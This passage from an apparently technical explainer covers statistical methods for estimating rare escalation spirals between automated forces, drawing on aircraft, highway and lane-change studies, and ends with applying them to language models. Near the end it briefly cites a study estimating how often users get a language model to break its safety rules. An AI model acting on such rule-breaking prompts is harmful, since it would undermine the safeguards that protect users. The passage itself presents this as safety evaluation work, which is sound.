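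In the second round, the analyst runs 1,000 chains with a mean of 0.93. About 6% of them reach 50 engagements, so the interim threshold is now the real threshold of 50. Weighted back to the original odds, the chains that reach 50 average 54.1 engagements, so the new mean is 53.1/54.1, or 0.98.

With a mean of 0.98 and each run stopped at its 50th engagement, the final estimate needs about 5,600 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with about 5,500 for the best mean in this family. Small batches are enough here because the new mean changes little when the average chain length changes. If the ten chains in the first round had averaged 12.5 engagements instead of 14, the new mean would have been 0.92 instead of 0.93.

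The three batches total about 7,600 runs, compared with 140 million for naive Monte Carlo. But an analyst who guessed a mean of 0.9 would also need about 7,600 runs. The cross-entropy method is more useful when there are too many parameters to guess.

### Aircraft encounters and highway traffic

The closest tests with more than one moving party come from aviation and road traffic. Corso and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kim and Kochenderfer that used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often an aircraft collision-avoidance system fails. Kim and Kochenderfer chose families of sampling distributions that can be refitted with an exact formula.

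*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports results for an encounter of this kind. One aircraft has a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend, and an intruder changes its own climb rate at random over 40 time steps. The two collide in about 2.2 runs out of 100,000. Each method made ten estimates, using 50,000 runs for each. The average error was 54% for naive Monte Carlo and 26% for a version of the cross-entropy method. Halving the error normally takes four times as many runs, so naive Monte Carlo would need roughly four times as many to match the cross-entropy result.

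In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six cars on about two kilometres of a Californian highway. Neural networks trained to imitate human drivers drove five of them, and the sixth was the self-driving car under test. They counted a run as dangerous if the shortest time to collision fell below a threshold. The method could vary the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as 404 numbers inside the neural networks that determine how the other drivers behave, but it could not change the tested car's policy.

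Under the learned proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. The proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo. In the return-fire model, the increase is more than 100,000-fold. O'Kelly and colleagues kept their proposals close to the original distribution, partly so that the drivers would still behave like people and partly because large changes to about 500 parameters would have made the weights unstable.

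Their speed-up also leaves out the runs used to learn the proposal. For a car that relied on lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and the final estimate took another 100,000. Judging by the reported standard errors, those final runs were as precise as between 94,000 and 444,000 naive runs, depending on the threshold. Naive Monte Carlo would therefore have been more precise with the same total of 600,000 runs. The method did better with a second car, which drove by camera and was about 15 times slower to simulate. It used 20,000 runs for learning and 50,000 for the estimate, and was more precise than 70,000 naive runs at three of the four thresholds.

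In O'Kelly and colleagues' comparison, seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates were lower than the naive estimates. The eight results aren't independent, because a run that passes one threshold often passes the next. A proposal distribution that neglected some kinds of accident would produce this pattern, but chance could also produce it.

The choice of severity measure also influenced what the method found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the tested car. A sideswipe brings another car closer to the centre than a rear-end collision does, so it counted as more severe, and the dangerous runs included many sideswipes. For two automated forces, measuring severity by the number of engagements could similarly steer the search towards long exchanges of interceptors and decoys, and away from short exchanges that sink ships.

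### When the same inputs can end differently

In the return-fire model, the program controls every random draw, but in many simulators some randomness remains after the analyst has fixed the inputs. In the highway simulation, even after the numbers inside a driver's neural network are chosen, the network still picks the driver's actions at random, so the same inputs can lead to a collision in one run and not in the next.

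Let *c*(*x*) be the chance that a run with inputs *x* becomes a spiral. If *c*(*x*) is always zero or one, the ideal proposal draws only the inputs that lead to spirals, in their original proportions. Otherwise, Corso and colleagues describe a result by Uesato and others that if the analyst runs each set of inputs once, the ideal proposal is proportional to *f*(*x*)√*c*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the original density. An input that leads to a spiral one time in 100 should therefore have its odds raised a tenth as much as an input that always does. If its odds were raised only a hundredth as much, its occasional spirals would have very large weights and make the estimate erratic.

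In *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, Cao and Choe (2018) extended the cross-entropy method to stochastic simulators. They run the same inputs several times to estimate how often those inputs lead to failure. Inputs that nearly always fail get fewer repeats, because another run would add little information.

Even the best choice of inputs can't remove randomness that the analyst doesn't control. In the earlier example, jamming raises both sides' mean number of replies to 0.9. If the analyst can control the jamming but not the replies, the best proposal for estimating the risk from jamming is to jam every encounter. Only 4.3% of those runs become spirals, so an estimate with a relative error of 10% still takes about 2,200 runs.

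Controlling more of the draws doesn't always help, though. The wind-turbine simulator that Cao and Choe studied uses over 8 million random variables in each run, and altering all of them would make the weights far too noisy. Chan and Kroese explain in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that the cross-entropy estimate becomes unreliable for this reason in some high-dimensional problems. They propose a version that they say doesn't deteriorate.

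### A confident underestimate

The cross-entropy method fails most seriously when the event can happen in more than one way. Delecki and colleagues tested it on a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the method learned to push it in only one direction, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. Their spread was only five percentage points, so an analyst who repeated the whole procedure would have got nearly the same wrong answer each time. The naive estimates varied far more, so the analyst could have seen that they were unreliable.

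This can happen with the faulty radar from the previous section, where both firing thresholds are five standard deviations out. Suppose the analyst samples from normal distributions with an adjustable average error. The ten most extreme readings in a first batch of 1,000 might be seven high and three low. A split at least this uneven occurs about a third of the time. The refit shifts the average error up by a little over one standard deviation. In the next batch, the most extreme readings will almost certainly all be high, because an equally extreme low reading would appear less than once in 500,000 runs. The method shifts the average further up, and the final estimate is half the true probability.

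A larger family of proposals doesn't necessarily help. In the jamming example, suppose the method can adjust both the probability of jamming and the mean number of replies in normal encounters. The refit sets the probability of jamming to the weighted share of selected runs that had it. A first batch of 1,000 runs contains one jammed encounter on average, and each jammed encounter has a 17% chance of reaching 11 engagements. In 84% of attempts, therefore, none of the ten selected runs involves jamming. The refit then sets the probability of jamming to zero, so jamming never appears in later runs. The estimate is again sixty times too low, and the weights again don't reveal the error.

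With 10,000 runs in the first batch, the chance of missing jamming in this way falls to 18%. In the other cases, the method usually corrects itself in the second round, when the weights show that jamming causes nearly all the spirals and the refit raises the probability of jamming to about 98%.

### Keeping other routes in view

One precaution is to blend each refit with the previous proposal. O'Kelly and colleagues gave the new fit 80% of the weight. In the jamming example, if no selected run involved jamming, the proposal's probability of jamming would fall to one in 5,000 after the first round and one in 25,000 after the second. It would never reach zero, so the estimate would still be right on average, but nearly every batch would miss the jammed spirals.

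Setting a minimum probability works better. If the analyst never lets the probability of jamming fall below 10%, a second round of 1,000 runs contains about 100 jammed encounters, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of them becomes a spiral. But the analyst can set a minimum only for a condition that the model already includes as a separate input.

Delecki and colleagues made the proposal depend on the current state of the simulation, using a neural network that takes the state at each time step and outputs the distribution of the next disturbance. For the pendulum, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so one proposal covered both routes. The researchers also replaced the sharp line between success and failure with a gradual transition, so that the network could learn from near misses. The table shows the average error of ten estimates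 and their spread.

| Test | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car and pedestrian | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Two aircraft | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

These are the best results here for systems that make one decision after another. The smallest errors don't mean much, because the "true" probabilities came from 10 million naive runs and are uncertain by 4% to 7%. A more elaborate method can still be unsafe. In the two-aircraft test, a proposal trained by reinforcement learning gave estimates 91% too low, with a spread of only ten percentage points. For two automated forces, a state-dependent proposal could raise the odds of a reply only when an exchange is about to die out, on either side's turn.

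Mixtures handle separate routes more directly. Cao and Choe combine several normal distributions, each of which can cover a different region of the inputs, and choose how many to include using a statistical criterion. In their wind-turbine study, this did about as well as a method that relied on a carefully built approximation of the simulator. A mixture fitted to the selected runs can still miss a route that none of those runs took.

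In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) try to make the mixture cover such routes. They pass several normal distributions through a normalizing flow, a learned reversible function that bends simple distributions into complicated shapes while keeping their probabilities computable. A penalty for overlap pushes the components apart. They also draw 30% to 50% of the early runs from a very broad distribution, and reduce this share to between 5% and 15% by the end of training. Helal and Elvira report accurate results on problems with several separate failure regions. But they recommend at least 1,000 rounds and found 100 runs per round satisfactory, which makes 100,000 runs before the final estimate. The runs for that estimate don't use the broad distribution, so they will probably miss any route that training missed.

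When each run takes hours, it is more practical to use a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator fitted to a small number of real runs. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use a Gaussian process, which predicts the simulator's output at untried inputs and gives an error bar for each prediction. They aim to need hundreds of runs instead of thousands. They also draw some of the runs from the original distribution, and prove that the method eventually explores every region, so it can't miss a route forever.

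Sampling from the original distribution may take a long time to reveal a rare condition. If an analyst has 300 runs and draws 20% of them from that distribution, those 60 runs have only a 6% chance of including a condition that occurs in one encounter out of 1,000. A surrogate can sometimes detect a dangerous region from the trend in nearby runs, but jamming that is either on or off produces no such trend. The method also assumes that the same inputs always give the same result, which isn't true of many conflict simulations.

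### Searching for one likely path

Analysts can also search for a route before they estimate its probability. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of all failures together. Adaptive stress testing does the second. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues treat the search as a game in which a learning program chooses the disturbances. The program looks for the most probable sequence that leads to the event. It tries different sequences using Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more trials on branches that have done well so far.

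The probability of that one sequence is a very poor estimate of the total probability of a spiral. In the return-fire model without jamming, the most likely sequence leading to 50 engagements is for each of the first 49 to provoke exactly one reply, which has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁶. The probability of a spiral is 7.3 in 10 million, about 2 × 10¹⁹ times higher, because an enormous number of other sequences also lead to one.

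A path found this way can still be very useful for building a proposal. With jamming included, the most likely path to 50 engagements goes through a jammed encounter. Jamming has only a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring, but it makes 49 consecutive replies so much more likely that this path is ten times as probable as the best path without it. A successful search would therefore find this path, which the cross-entropy method misses in 84% of attempts. The analyst could then jam half of the runs, as in the previous section.

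The analyst should base the proposal on the condition that made the path possible rather than on the path itself, because a proposal concentrated on 49 single replies would hardly ever produce the other spirals, and their weights would be huge when it did.

The search can also stop too early. Delecki and colleagues note that such methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely one. The most likely path needn't belong to the route with the largest total probability, since many moderately unlikely paths can together be more probable than one likelier path. After finding the jamming route, the analyst should exclude it and search again, because a forgotten firing mode or a faulty software update may provide another.

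## How does multilevel splitting reach a spiral in stages?

Multilevel splitting saves the runs that have come closest to a spiral, copies them, and continues each copy with fresh random inputs. It draws every input from the original scenario distribution, so the analyst doesn't need to know which inputs to make more common. The analyst does need a measure of how close a run is to becoming a spiral, and a poor measure can waste most of the computation. With a nearly ideal measure, splitting needs roughly 20,000 to 30,000 partial runs to estimate the probability of 50 engagements in the return-fire model with a relative error of 10%, while naive Monte Carlo needs 140 million complete runs.

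### A product of larger probabilities

The number that shows how close a run is to a spiral is its progress measure. (Papers on splitting call it an importance function or a score function.) A level is a value of the progress measure at which the method copies the runs that reach it. If every spiral has to pass *m* levels in order, then

*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₘ

where *q*₁ is the probability of reaching the first level, and each later *q* is the probability that a run at one level reaches the next.

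The simplest progress measure in the return-fire model is the number of engagements so far. The exact formula for chain sizes gives the probabilities for six levels.

| Level (engagements) | Share of runs at the previous level that reach it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 16.9% |
| 20 | 6.1% |
| 30 | 8.5% |
| 40 | 9.8% |
| 50 | 10.6% |

The product of the six stage probabilities is 7.3 in 10 million, but each is at least 6%, so a batch of 1,000 runs can give a rough estimate of each. About 81 of the first 1,000 runs reach five engagements. The program saves the state of each one at that moment and starts the second stage with a total of 1,000 runs copied from those 81 states. About 169 of these runs reach ten engagements and supply the states for the third stage. After six stages, the program multiplies the shares of runs that succeeded in each stage to estimate the probability of a spiral.

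An estimate of a share *q* from *n* runs has relative variance (1 − *q*)/(*nq*), and the relative variance of the final estimate is approximately the sum over the stages. If the *m* levels are equally hard to reach, each *q* is *p*^(1/*m*) and this sum is *m*(1 − *q*)/(*nq*). The table applies this formula to the return-fire model.

| Levels | Chance of reaching each | Runs per level for 10% relative error | Partial runs in total |
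|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 0.00007% | 140 million | 140 million |
| 3 | 0.9% | 33,000 | 99,000 |
| 6 | 9.5% | 5,700 | 34,000 |
| 9 | 21% | 3,400 | 31,000 |
| 20 | 49% | 2,100 | 41,000 |
| 50 | 75% | 1,600 | 82,000 |

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) describes the same trade-off. Most runs fail to reach the next level if there are too few levels, and the program spends its time copying runs if there are too many. The best number here is about nine, but anything from six to 20 works nearly as well.

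These figures assume that every run that reaches a level has the same chance of becoming a spiral. When progress is measured by the number of engagements, that chance differs between runs, so the real error would be larger.

### Fixed effort, RESTART and adaptive splitting

The procedure above is fixed-effort splitting, which starts every stage with the same number of runs. Another option is to make a set number of copies of every run that reaches a level, for example ten, and count each copy as a tenth of that run. The program can then follow one starting run at a time, but the number of copies is hard to control because the copying is itself a branching process. If one run in five reaches the next level and each of those becomes ten, the branching ratio is two, and each starting run becomes about 500 after nine levels. If only one in 20 reaches the next level, the ratio is one half and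 the runs soon die out. Dean and Dupuis prove more generally that the number of runs stays manageable only if copying doesn't add runs faster than the levels remove them.

RESTART also makes a set number of copies at each level. When a run falls back below the level where it split, RESTART discards the extra copies and continues only one. This saves time when runs can lose progress, for example because the shooting dies down.

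Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader introduced in 2007, chooses the levels as it goes. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, describe these steps:

1. Simulate *n* complete runs, and score each by the highest value of the progress measure it reached.
2. Remove the run with the lowest score.
3. Choose one of the other runs at random, copy it up to the moment it first exceeded the removed run's score, and continue the copy with fresh random inputs.
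4. Repeat until every run has passed the top level.

Each round discards one run in *n*, so it multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/*n*. After *Q* rounds, the estimate is (1 − 1/*n*)^*Q* times the share of the final runs that are spirals.

The program has to remove all the runs that tie for the lowest score together. If the score is the number of engagements, about 607 of the first 1,000 runs in the return-fire model tie for last place because they end after a single shot, so the program removes all 607 and multiplies the estimate by 0.393. If all the runs tie below the top level, none are left to copy and the estimate is zero.

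All three methods can give unbiased estimates. Fixed effort does so if the analyst sets the levels in advance. For methods that make a set number of copies, Dean and Dupuis show that the weights of a run's copies must add up to one on average, as ten copies worth a tenth each do. It is less obvious that the adaptive method is unbiased, since the same runs determine both the levels and the estimate. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that it is, for any number of runs and nearly any progress measure, as long as the algorithm finishes and every spiral passes the top level.

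Bréhier and Lelièvre point out two practical uses of this result. A team can run many small copies of the algorithm on separate processors and average the results, including the zeros. It can also repeat the estimate with a different progress measure and check that the two confidence intervals overlap.

For an idealised version of the adaptive method, Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018) prove in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that the relative variance is about |ln *p*|/*n* for large *n*. As the number of levels grows, the formula *m*(1 − *q*)/(*nq*) approaches the same value. In the return-fire model |ln *p*| is 14.1, so 1,000 runs give a relative error of √(14.1/1,000), or about 12%. A relative error of 10% takes about 1,400 runs and 20,000 replacements. The error grows very slowly as the event becomes rarer. For a probability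 of one in a billion, 1,000 runs would still give a relative error of about 14%.

"Idealised" means each replacement is an independent draw from all the runs that could have passed the current level. Copying a run partway through achieves this only with the best possible progress measure, so 12% is a best-case target.

### What the simulator has to save

Splitting requires a simulator that can save its state in the middle of a run and restart from that state many times. Fixed effort needs one saved state for each run that reaches a level. The adaptive method must be able to return to many points in a run, because the starting point of the next copy isn't known in advance.

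The saved state has to include everything that affects the future. This includes positions, ammunition, missiles in flight and each policy's memory, which is easy to forget. Suppose A's policy fires more readily after each loss. If restoring a state erases the policy's record of losses, the copies will be less likely to escalate than the run they came from, and the estimate will be too low. The saved state also has to include the recent observations that a neural network stores, and any evidence a tracking filter has accumulated, such as a minute of data on whether a radar return is a missile.

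Each copy of a run must use new random inputs, however. Many simulators save the state of their random-number generator with the rest of the simulation state. Restoring it would make all the copies continue identically, so a thousand copies would provide no more information than one.

The simulation state stores some random draws as countdowns. For example, the simulator may have decided at the first shot that the supervisor will react after ten minutes. If every copy keeps that countdown, they all have the same slow supervisor. If the program draws a new reaction time for a copy, it should draw only from the times that are still possible. Suppose again that the supervisor takes two minutes in nine runs out of ten and ten minutes in the other. If the program copies a run after three minutes without a reaction, the supervisor must be a slow one, but a draw from the original distribution would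 give two minutes 90% of the time. Dengler and colleagues use this kind of redrawing in reliability models so that more copies can reach the states that matter. In their experiments, redrawing and a method for dropping hopeless runs substantially improved the accuracy of the estimates.

Sudden events that are equally likely at every moment need no correction, because the time already waited does not help predict the time left. *Interacting Particle System based estimation of reach probability* studies splitting for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, and notes that the way the program simulates such a system plays a central role.

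Subset simulation is an alternative when the simulator can't save its state. It keeps the random inputs for each of the most severe runs, changes some of them slightly, and reruns the simulation from the beginning. The new run replaces the old one only if it still reaches the current level. Most versions choose the levels from the same runs they use for the estimate, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the batches grow.

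*Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) applies subset simulation to aircraft, where "conflict" means flying too close together. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 papers on testing self-driving systems. One of them, from 2025, uses subset simulation with real data on cars following each other. Its aim, according to the review, is to generate dangerous scenarios for testing. For return fire, subset simulation may be less efficient than copying, because changing one early hit or miss can remove the rest of the chain.

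### The best progress measure

The ideal progress measure is the committor, the probability that a run in its present state will become a spiral. If all the runs that reach a level have the same chance of becoming a spiral, it makes no difference which of them the program copies. An analyst who knew the committor for every state would already know *p*, which is its value at the start of a run. But adaptive splitting uses only the order of the scores, so an approximation works well if it ranks the states correctly.

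In the return-fire model, the ideal measure depends on the number of engagements so far and the number still unanswered, meaning the program has not yet drawn their replies. A formula similar to the one for chain sizes gives the exact chance of reaching 50 engagements.

| Engagements so far | Unanswered | Chance of a spiral |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 in 185 |
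| 12 | 8 | 1 in 1,000 |

As a progress measure, the engagement count ranks the first three states equally, but one of them is a dead chain and the other two differ by a factor of almost 100 in their chance of becoming a spiral. The count also ranks the last state, with 12 engagements and eight unanswered, below all the others, although it is 18 times as likely to become a spiral as the state with 20 engagements and one unanswered.

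Such differences are common among runs that have just reached ten engagements. The 19% with only one unanswered engagement produce 2% of the eventual spirals, while the 10% with five or more produce 42%. A program that copies all these runs equally will spend most of its time on chains that are about to end, and its estimate will depend heavily on how many runs with a better chance of spiraling it happened to include.

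A better progress measure is the number of engagements so far plus three times the number unanswered. It ranks most states in roughly the right order, and the analyst can calculate it instantly. But a run with 20 engagements, 11 of them unanswered, gets the same score as a run that has just reached its 50th engagement with one unanswered, so the program should give the top score only when the 50th engagement occurs.

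In a detailed simulation, the unanswered engagements correspond to anything about to produce more fire, such as missiles in flight, batteries locked onto a target, and drones on their way to a launcher. A good progress measure would include them all and give more weight to those that usually provoke more replies.

The progress measure should also include the time remaining. Thirty engagements are much more dangerous with eight minutes left before the horizon than with ten seconds left. Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019) illustrate the choice of measure in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* with a coin that lands heads one time in 80. The rare event is at least three heads in eight flips. Two possible progress measures are the number of heads so far and that number multiplied by the number of flips left.

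The product correctly gives zero to a run with two heads and no flips left. But it gives 7 to a run with one head and seven flips left, and only 2 to a run with two heads and one flip left, although the second is four times as likely to succeed (1.25% against 0.31%). A good progress measure isn't obvious even for eight coin flips, and it will be much harder to find one for two air-defence systems.

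Dengler and colleagues also stop runs that can no longer succeed in the time remaining. If each side can fire at most once a second, an exchange can grow by at most ten engagements in five seconds, so a run that still needs 20 with five seconds left can be stopped. This saves computing time without changing the estimate, because the run would have scored zero.

Some programs derive the progress measure automatically. Dengler and colleagues describe a common approach, which works backwards from the event and counts the fewest steps that could lead to it. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, list the tool hpnmg, which derives a measure and then applies fixed effort or RESTART. In the return-fire model, as long as an engagement is unanswered, the fewest steps is 50 minus the engagements so far. This measure would exclude dead chains, but it would give two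 chains with the same number of engagements the same score even if one had a single unanswered engagement and the other had eight. These methods also need a model whose rules a program can read. A neural network has no such rules, so the analyst may have to learn the progress measure from earlier runs.

### Two cars changing lanes

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) reports the published test closest to two automated forces. Two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road decide at the same moment to move into a gap in the middle lane. One car becomes aware of the other once they are close enough. After a random delay averaging 0.6 seconds, it estimates the time to a collision and returns to its original lane if that time is ten seconds or less. The other car never reacts. Random disturbances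 affect both cars' positions. The researchers chose settings in which the cars would collide if neither was aware of the other.

The saved state is a good example of a complete one. For the aware car, it includes the car's own motion, its estimate of the other car's position, direction and speed, and the time since it detected the other car.

The progress measure is how close the cars are. Zaker and colleagues drew six nested ellipses around each car, the largest twice the size of the smallest, which fits tightly around the car. A run reaches a level when the matching ellipses of the two cars touch, and contact between the innermost pair counts as a collision. The team used fixed effort with 100 runs per level. If 30 runs reach a level, for example, the program makes three copies of each and fills the remaining ten places with runs chosen at random from the 30. The team repeated the procedure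 100 times for each of five sizes of the area in which the aware car notices the other.

| Size of awareness area (innermost ellipse = 1) | Collisions per million, splitting | Collisions per million, naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 191 | 180 |
| 1.6275 | 86 | 79 |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.54 | 0 |

Increasing the size of the awareness area by about 10% reduced the estimated risk by a factor of 350. At the two smallest sizes, splitting and naive Monte Carlo agreed to within 10%. At the other three, naive Monte Carlo produced no collisions, and the paper contains no other check on the splitting estimates. Finding no collisions can't confirm an estimate of 0.54 in a million, though Zaker and colleagues take it as evidence that splitting is more precise.

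The zero at the middle size may even count against splitting. The results don't include the number of naive runs, but estimates of exactly 180 and 79 per million suggest a million runs for each size. If so, and if the splitting estimate of 7.6 per million is right, the expected number of collisions at the middle size would be seven or eight, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 2,000. Either there were fewer naive runs at that size or the splitting estimate is too high. The paper reports only the mean of the 100 repetitions, not their spread, which would help show how reliable the estimates are.

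A hundred runs per level also seems too few for the rarest case. The two outermost ellipses, at 2 and 1.8, lie outside the largest awareness area. Since the cars are on course to collide until one of them reacts, nearly every run should reach those two levels. The chance of passing through the other four would then be about 0.54 in a million. If those four were equally hard to reach, fewer than three runs in 100 would reach each level from the one before, and about a quarter of the repetitions would lose all their runs before a collision.

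Distance has the same weakness as the engagement count. A car that has started to turn back is much safer than one at the same distance that hasn't reacted, but the ellipses treat them alike.

The test shows that splitting can work when one automated system responds to another. But only one of the two cars responds, so the simulation contains no chain of replies.

### Free flight and drones

*Free flight collision risk estimation by sequential Monte Carlo simulation* (Blom, Krystul and colleagues, 2006) applies splitting to an encounter between eight aircraft in free flight, a proposed system in which crews choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other traffic. Free flight resembles an exchange of fire in that each crew's manoeuvre can force another crew to respond.

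Blom, Ma and Bakker (2018) report in *Interacting Particle System-based Estimation of Reach Probability* that the state of that model combined 490 discrete conditions with 28 continuous variables, and that it took a very large number of runs to keep the surviving ones from becoming too few or too similar. A simulation of two air-defence networks would probably have a larger state, so a few hundred runs per level are unlikely to be enough.

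Splitting can also miss equipment failures. A failure may be much rarer than any single step towards a collision, so a batch may contain no run in which one happens. Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) adapted splitting to air traffic models that rarely switch between modes. Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021) studied drone collisions by combining splitting with a separate calculation for failures that affect the whole system.

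### Missed routes, sudden jumps and common ancestors

The jamming in the return-fire model is a rare switch of this kind. It affects one encounter in 1,000 but causes nearly all the spirals, and splitting misses it about as often as the cross-entropy method does. In 83% of attempts with 1,000 runs per level, no jammed run reaches ten engagements, and the final estimate is about 0.73 in a million instead of 44. The method is unbiased only because the other attempts give estimates that are far too high.

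Repeating the whole procedure would probably reveal the problem. In 20 repetitions, there is a 98% chance that at least one jammed run reaches ten engagements, and the results would differ enormously. An analyst who already suspects jamming can do better by calculating the normal and jammed cases separately, as Stroeve and colleagues do. The analyst uses splitting for the normal encounters and ordinary runs for the jammed ones, where about 2,200 are enough, then weights the two results by 0.999 and 0.001.

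Splitting is also less useful when runs jump past several levels at once. If ten batteries with the same software all fire together, a chain can go from 8 engagements to 18 in one step. The program can count such a run as having reached every level in between, so the estimate remains unbiased, but copying can't make the jump more common. If a spiral could result only from a single one-in-a-million sensor error at the start, splitting would have no earlier stage to copy and would be no better than naive Monte Carlo.

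Even when each stage goes well, many of the final spirals descend from the same original runs, so they vary less than independent spirals would. If there are nine levels and one run in five reaches each, 1,000 runs per level produce about 200 spirals in the last stage, but these descend from only about 44 of the original 1,000 runs. With 100 runs per level, the 20 or so final spirals descend from about four. A poor progress measure reduces the variety further. In an extreme case, every spiral comes from the same starting position and the same false track, so the results show only one way an exchange could escalate.

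An analyst who treats 200 spirals with shared ancestors as independent will also report error bars that are too narrow. The simplest solution is to repeat the entire procedure independently, perhaps 20 times, and calculate the error from the spread of the results. Another useful check is to count how many of the original runs have descendants among the spirals. If that number is close to one, the batches are too small or the progress measure is poor.

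### Splitting or importance sampling?

In the return-fire model, importance sampling is more efficient than splitting. For a relative error of 10%, it needs about 5,500 runs with the best mean number of replies, while splitting needs at least 21,000 partial runs. But this model suits importance sampling unusually well, because changing a single number makes spirals common without distorting them, and few detailed simulations have such a number.

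Splitting usually works better than importance sampling when a spiral depends on many small random events, such as 1,000 sensor errors per run, because it doesn't alter their odds and so doesn't need importance weights, which would be noisy. It is also easier to apply to a complicated simulator, because the analyst doesn't have to calculate each draw's probability under two distributions. With splitting, the policies encounter only situations that could arise under the original scenario distribution.

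Splitting also fails differently from importance sampling. Dean and Dupuis note that a run's weight in splitting cannot exceed one, whereas an importance weight has no upper limit. A bad progress measure in splitting therefore usually produces too many results of zero, which the analyst can see, and in the worst case wastes the computation. Both methods can still miss an entire route to a spiral.

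Importance sampling is a better choice than splitting when spirals are rare because they depend on a few known random draws, such as a single extreme radar reading at the start of a run, or when the simulator can't save its state.

For two automated forces, it may work best to use importance sampling for the few rare conditions that start an exchange, such as jamming or a false track, and splitting for the long chain of replies that follows. Each run would start with the importance weight of its initial conditions, and its copies would share that weight equally. If half the runs were jammed, for example, a jammed run would start with a weight of 0.002, and each of its ten copies at the first level would have a weight of 0.0002.

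## Can these methods be used when learned policies or language models make the decisions?

Importance sampling and splitting can work on a learned policy or a language model, as long as the analyst controls the random draws behind its decisions. A method published in September 2026 can estimate probabilities below one in 10 million for a small language model, usually to within a factor of ten, from about a thousand weighted samples. But it measures simple events involving only one model, such as a particular word appearing in a short text.

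### Where the chance comes in

A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so if it always takes its highest-scoring action, the same radar picture always produces the same action. The only randomness is then in what the network observes, and the policy has no action probabilities to reweight.

A language model's output usually depends on random draws. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program then draws one at random. A proposal distribution can change these probabilities. Each token then contributes a ratio, its original probability divided by its probability under the proposal, and the importance weight of the run is the product of these ratios. At "temperature zero", a setting that always takes the most probable token, there are no random draws, and the model is as predictable as any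 other fixed network.

Long texts make the product of ratios very noisy, just as a thousand shifted sensor errors did. The average decision in *AI Arms and Influence* is 1,200 words, or roughly 1,600 tokens. If changing the odds of each token added as much noise as shifting one sensor error by a tenth of a standard deviation, a single decision would multiply the number of runs needed by e^16, or nearly nine million. The analyst could instead change the odds of only the few tokens that name the chosen action, but forcing a strike after a page of arguments for restraint produces runs with almost no weight, whereas the strikes that occur under the original odds probably follow arguments for striking.

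Importance weights also require the token probabilities. Anyone who has the model's parameters can calculate them, but a company that sells access to a model may return only the text. Splitting doesn't need them. The saved state of a language model is mostly its transcript, so the program can copy both sides' transcripts when an exchange reaches a level and continue each copy with fresh draws. The copy has to include any private notes or reasoning that the model will read again. At temperature zero, the copies would all continue identically unless the simulator supplied new randomness.

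### When a small change flips the decision

Suppose a learned policy orders a battery to fire when its threat score passes 0.5, and moving a single aircraft by ten metres raises the score from 0.499 to 0.501. A progress measure built from positions and speeds would rate these two states as almost equally dangerous, although only the second starts an exchange. An analyst can read the firing boundary from a hand-written rule, but a network's boundary could be anywhere, and there may be small pockets of "fire" inside a large region of "hold". Much of the computation in splitting would then go to copying runs that the progress measure wrongly rates as close to a spiral.

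The network's scores partly solve this problem, because the gap between the score for "fire" and the score for the best alternative usually changes gradually even though the decision changes suddenly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a gap of this kind as the progress measure for splitting. For return fire, an analyst would have to combine the gap with the number of unanswered engagements, since the gap only measures how close the network is to firing the next shot.

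Another option is to learn the measure from examples. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns each input into a list of numbers in which failures and normal cases lie in different regions, then scores new inputs by how close they are to the failures. It uses these scores to set the levels for subset simulation. On altered images of handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a conventional measure. The paper also estimates how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules. These estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average, but the reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates may be further than 2.6% from the true values. The scoring rule that did best on the digits did worse on the language-model data.

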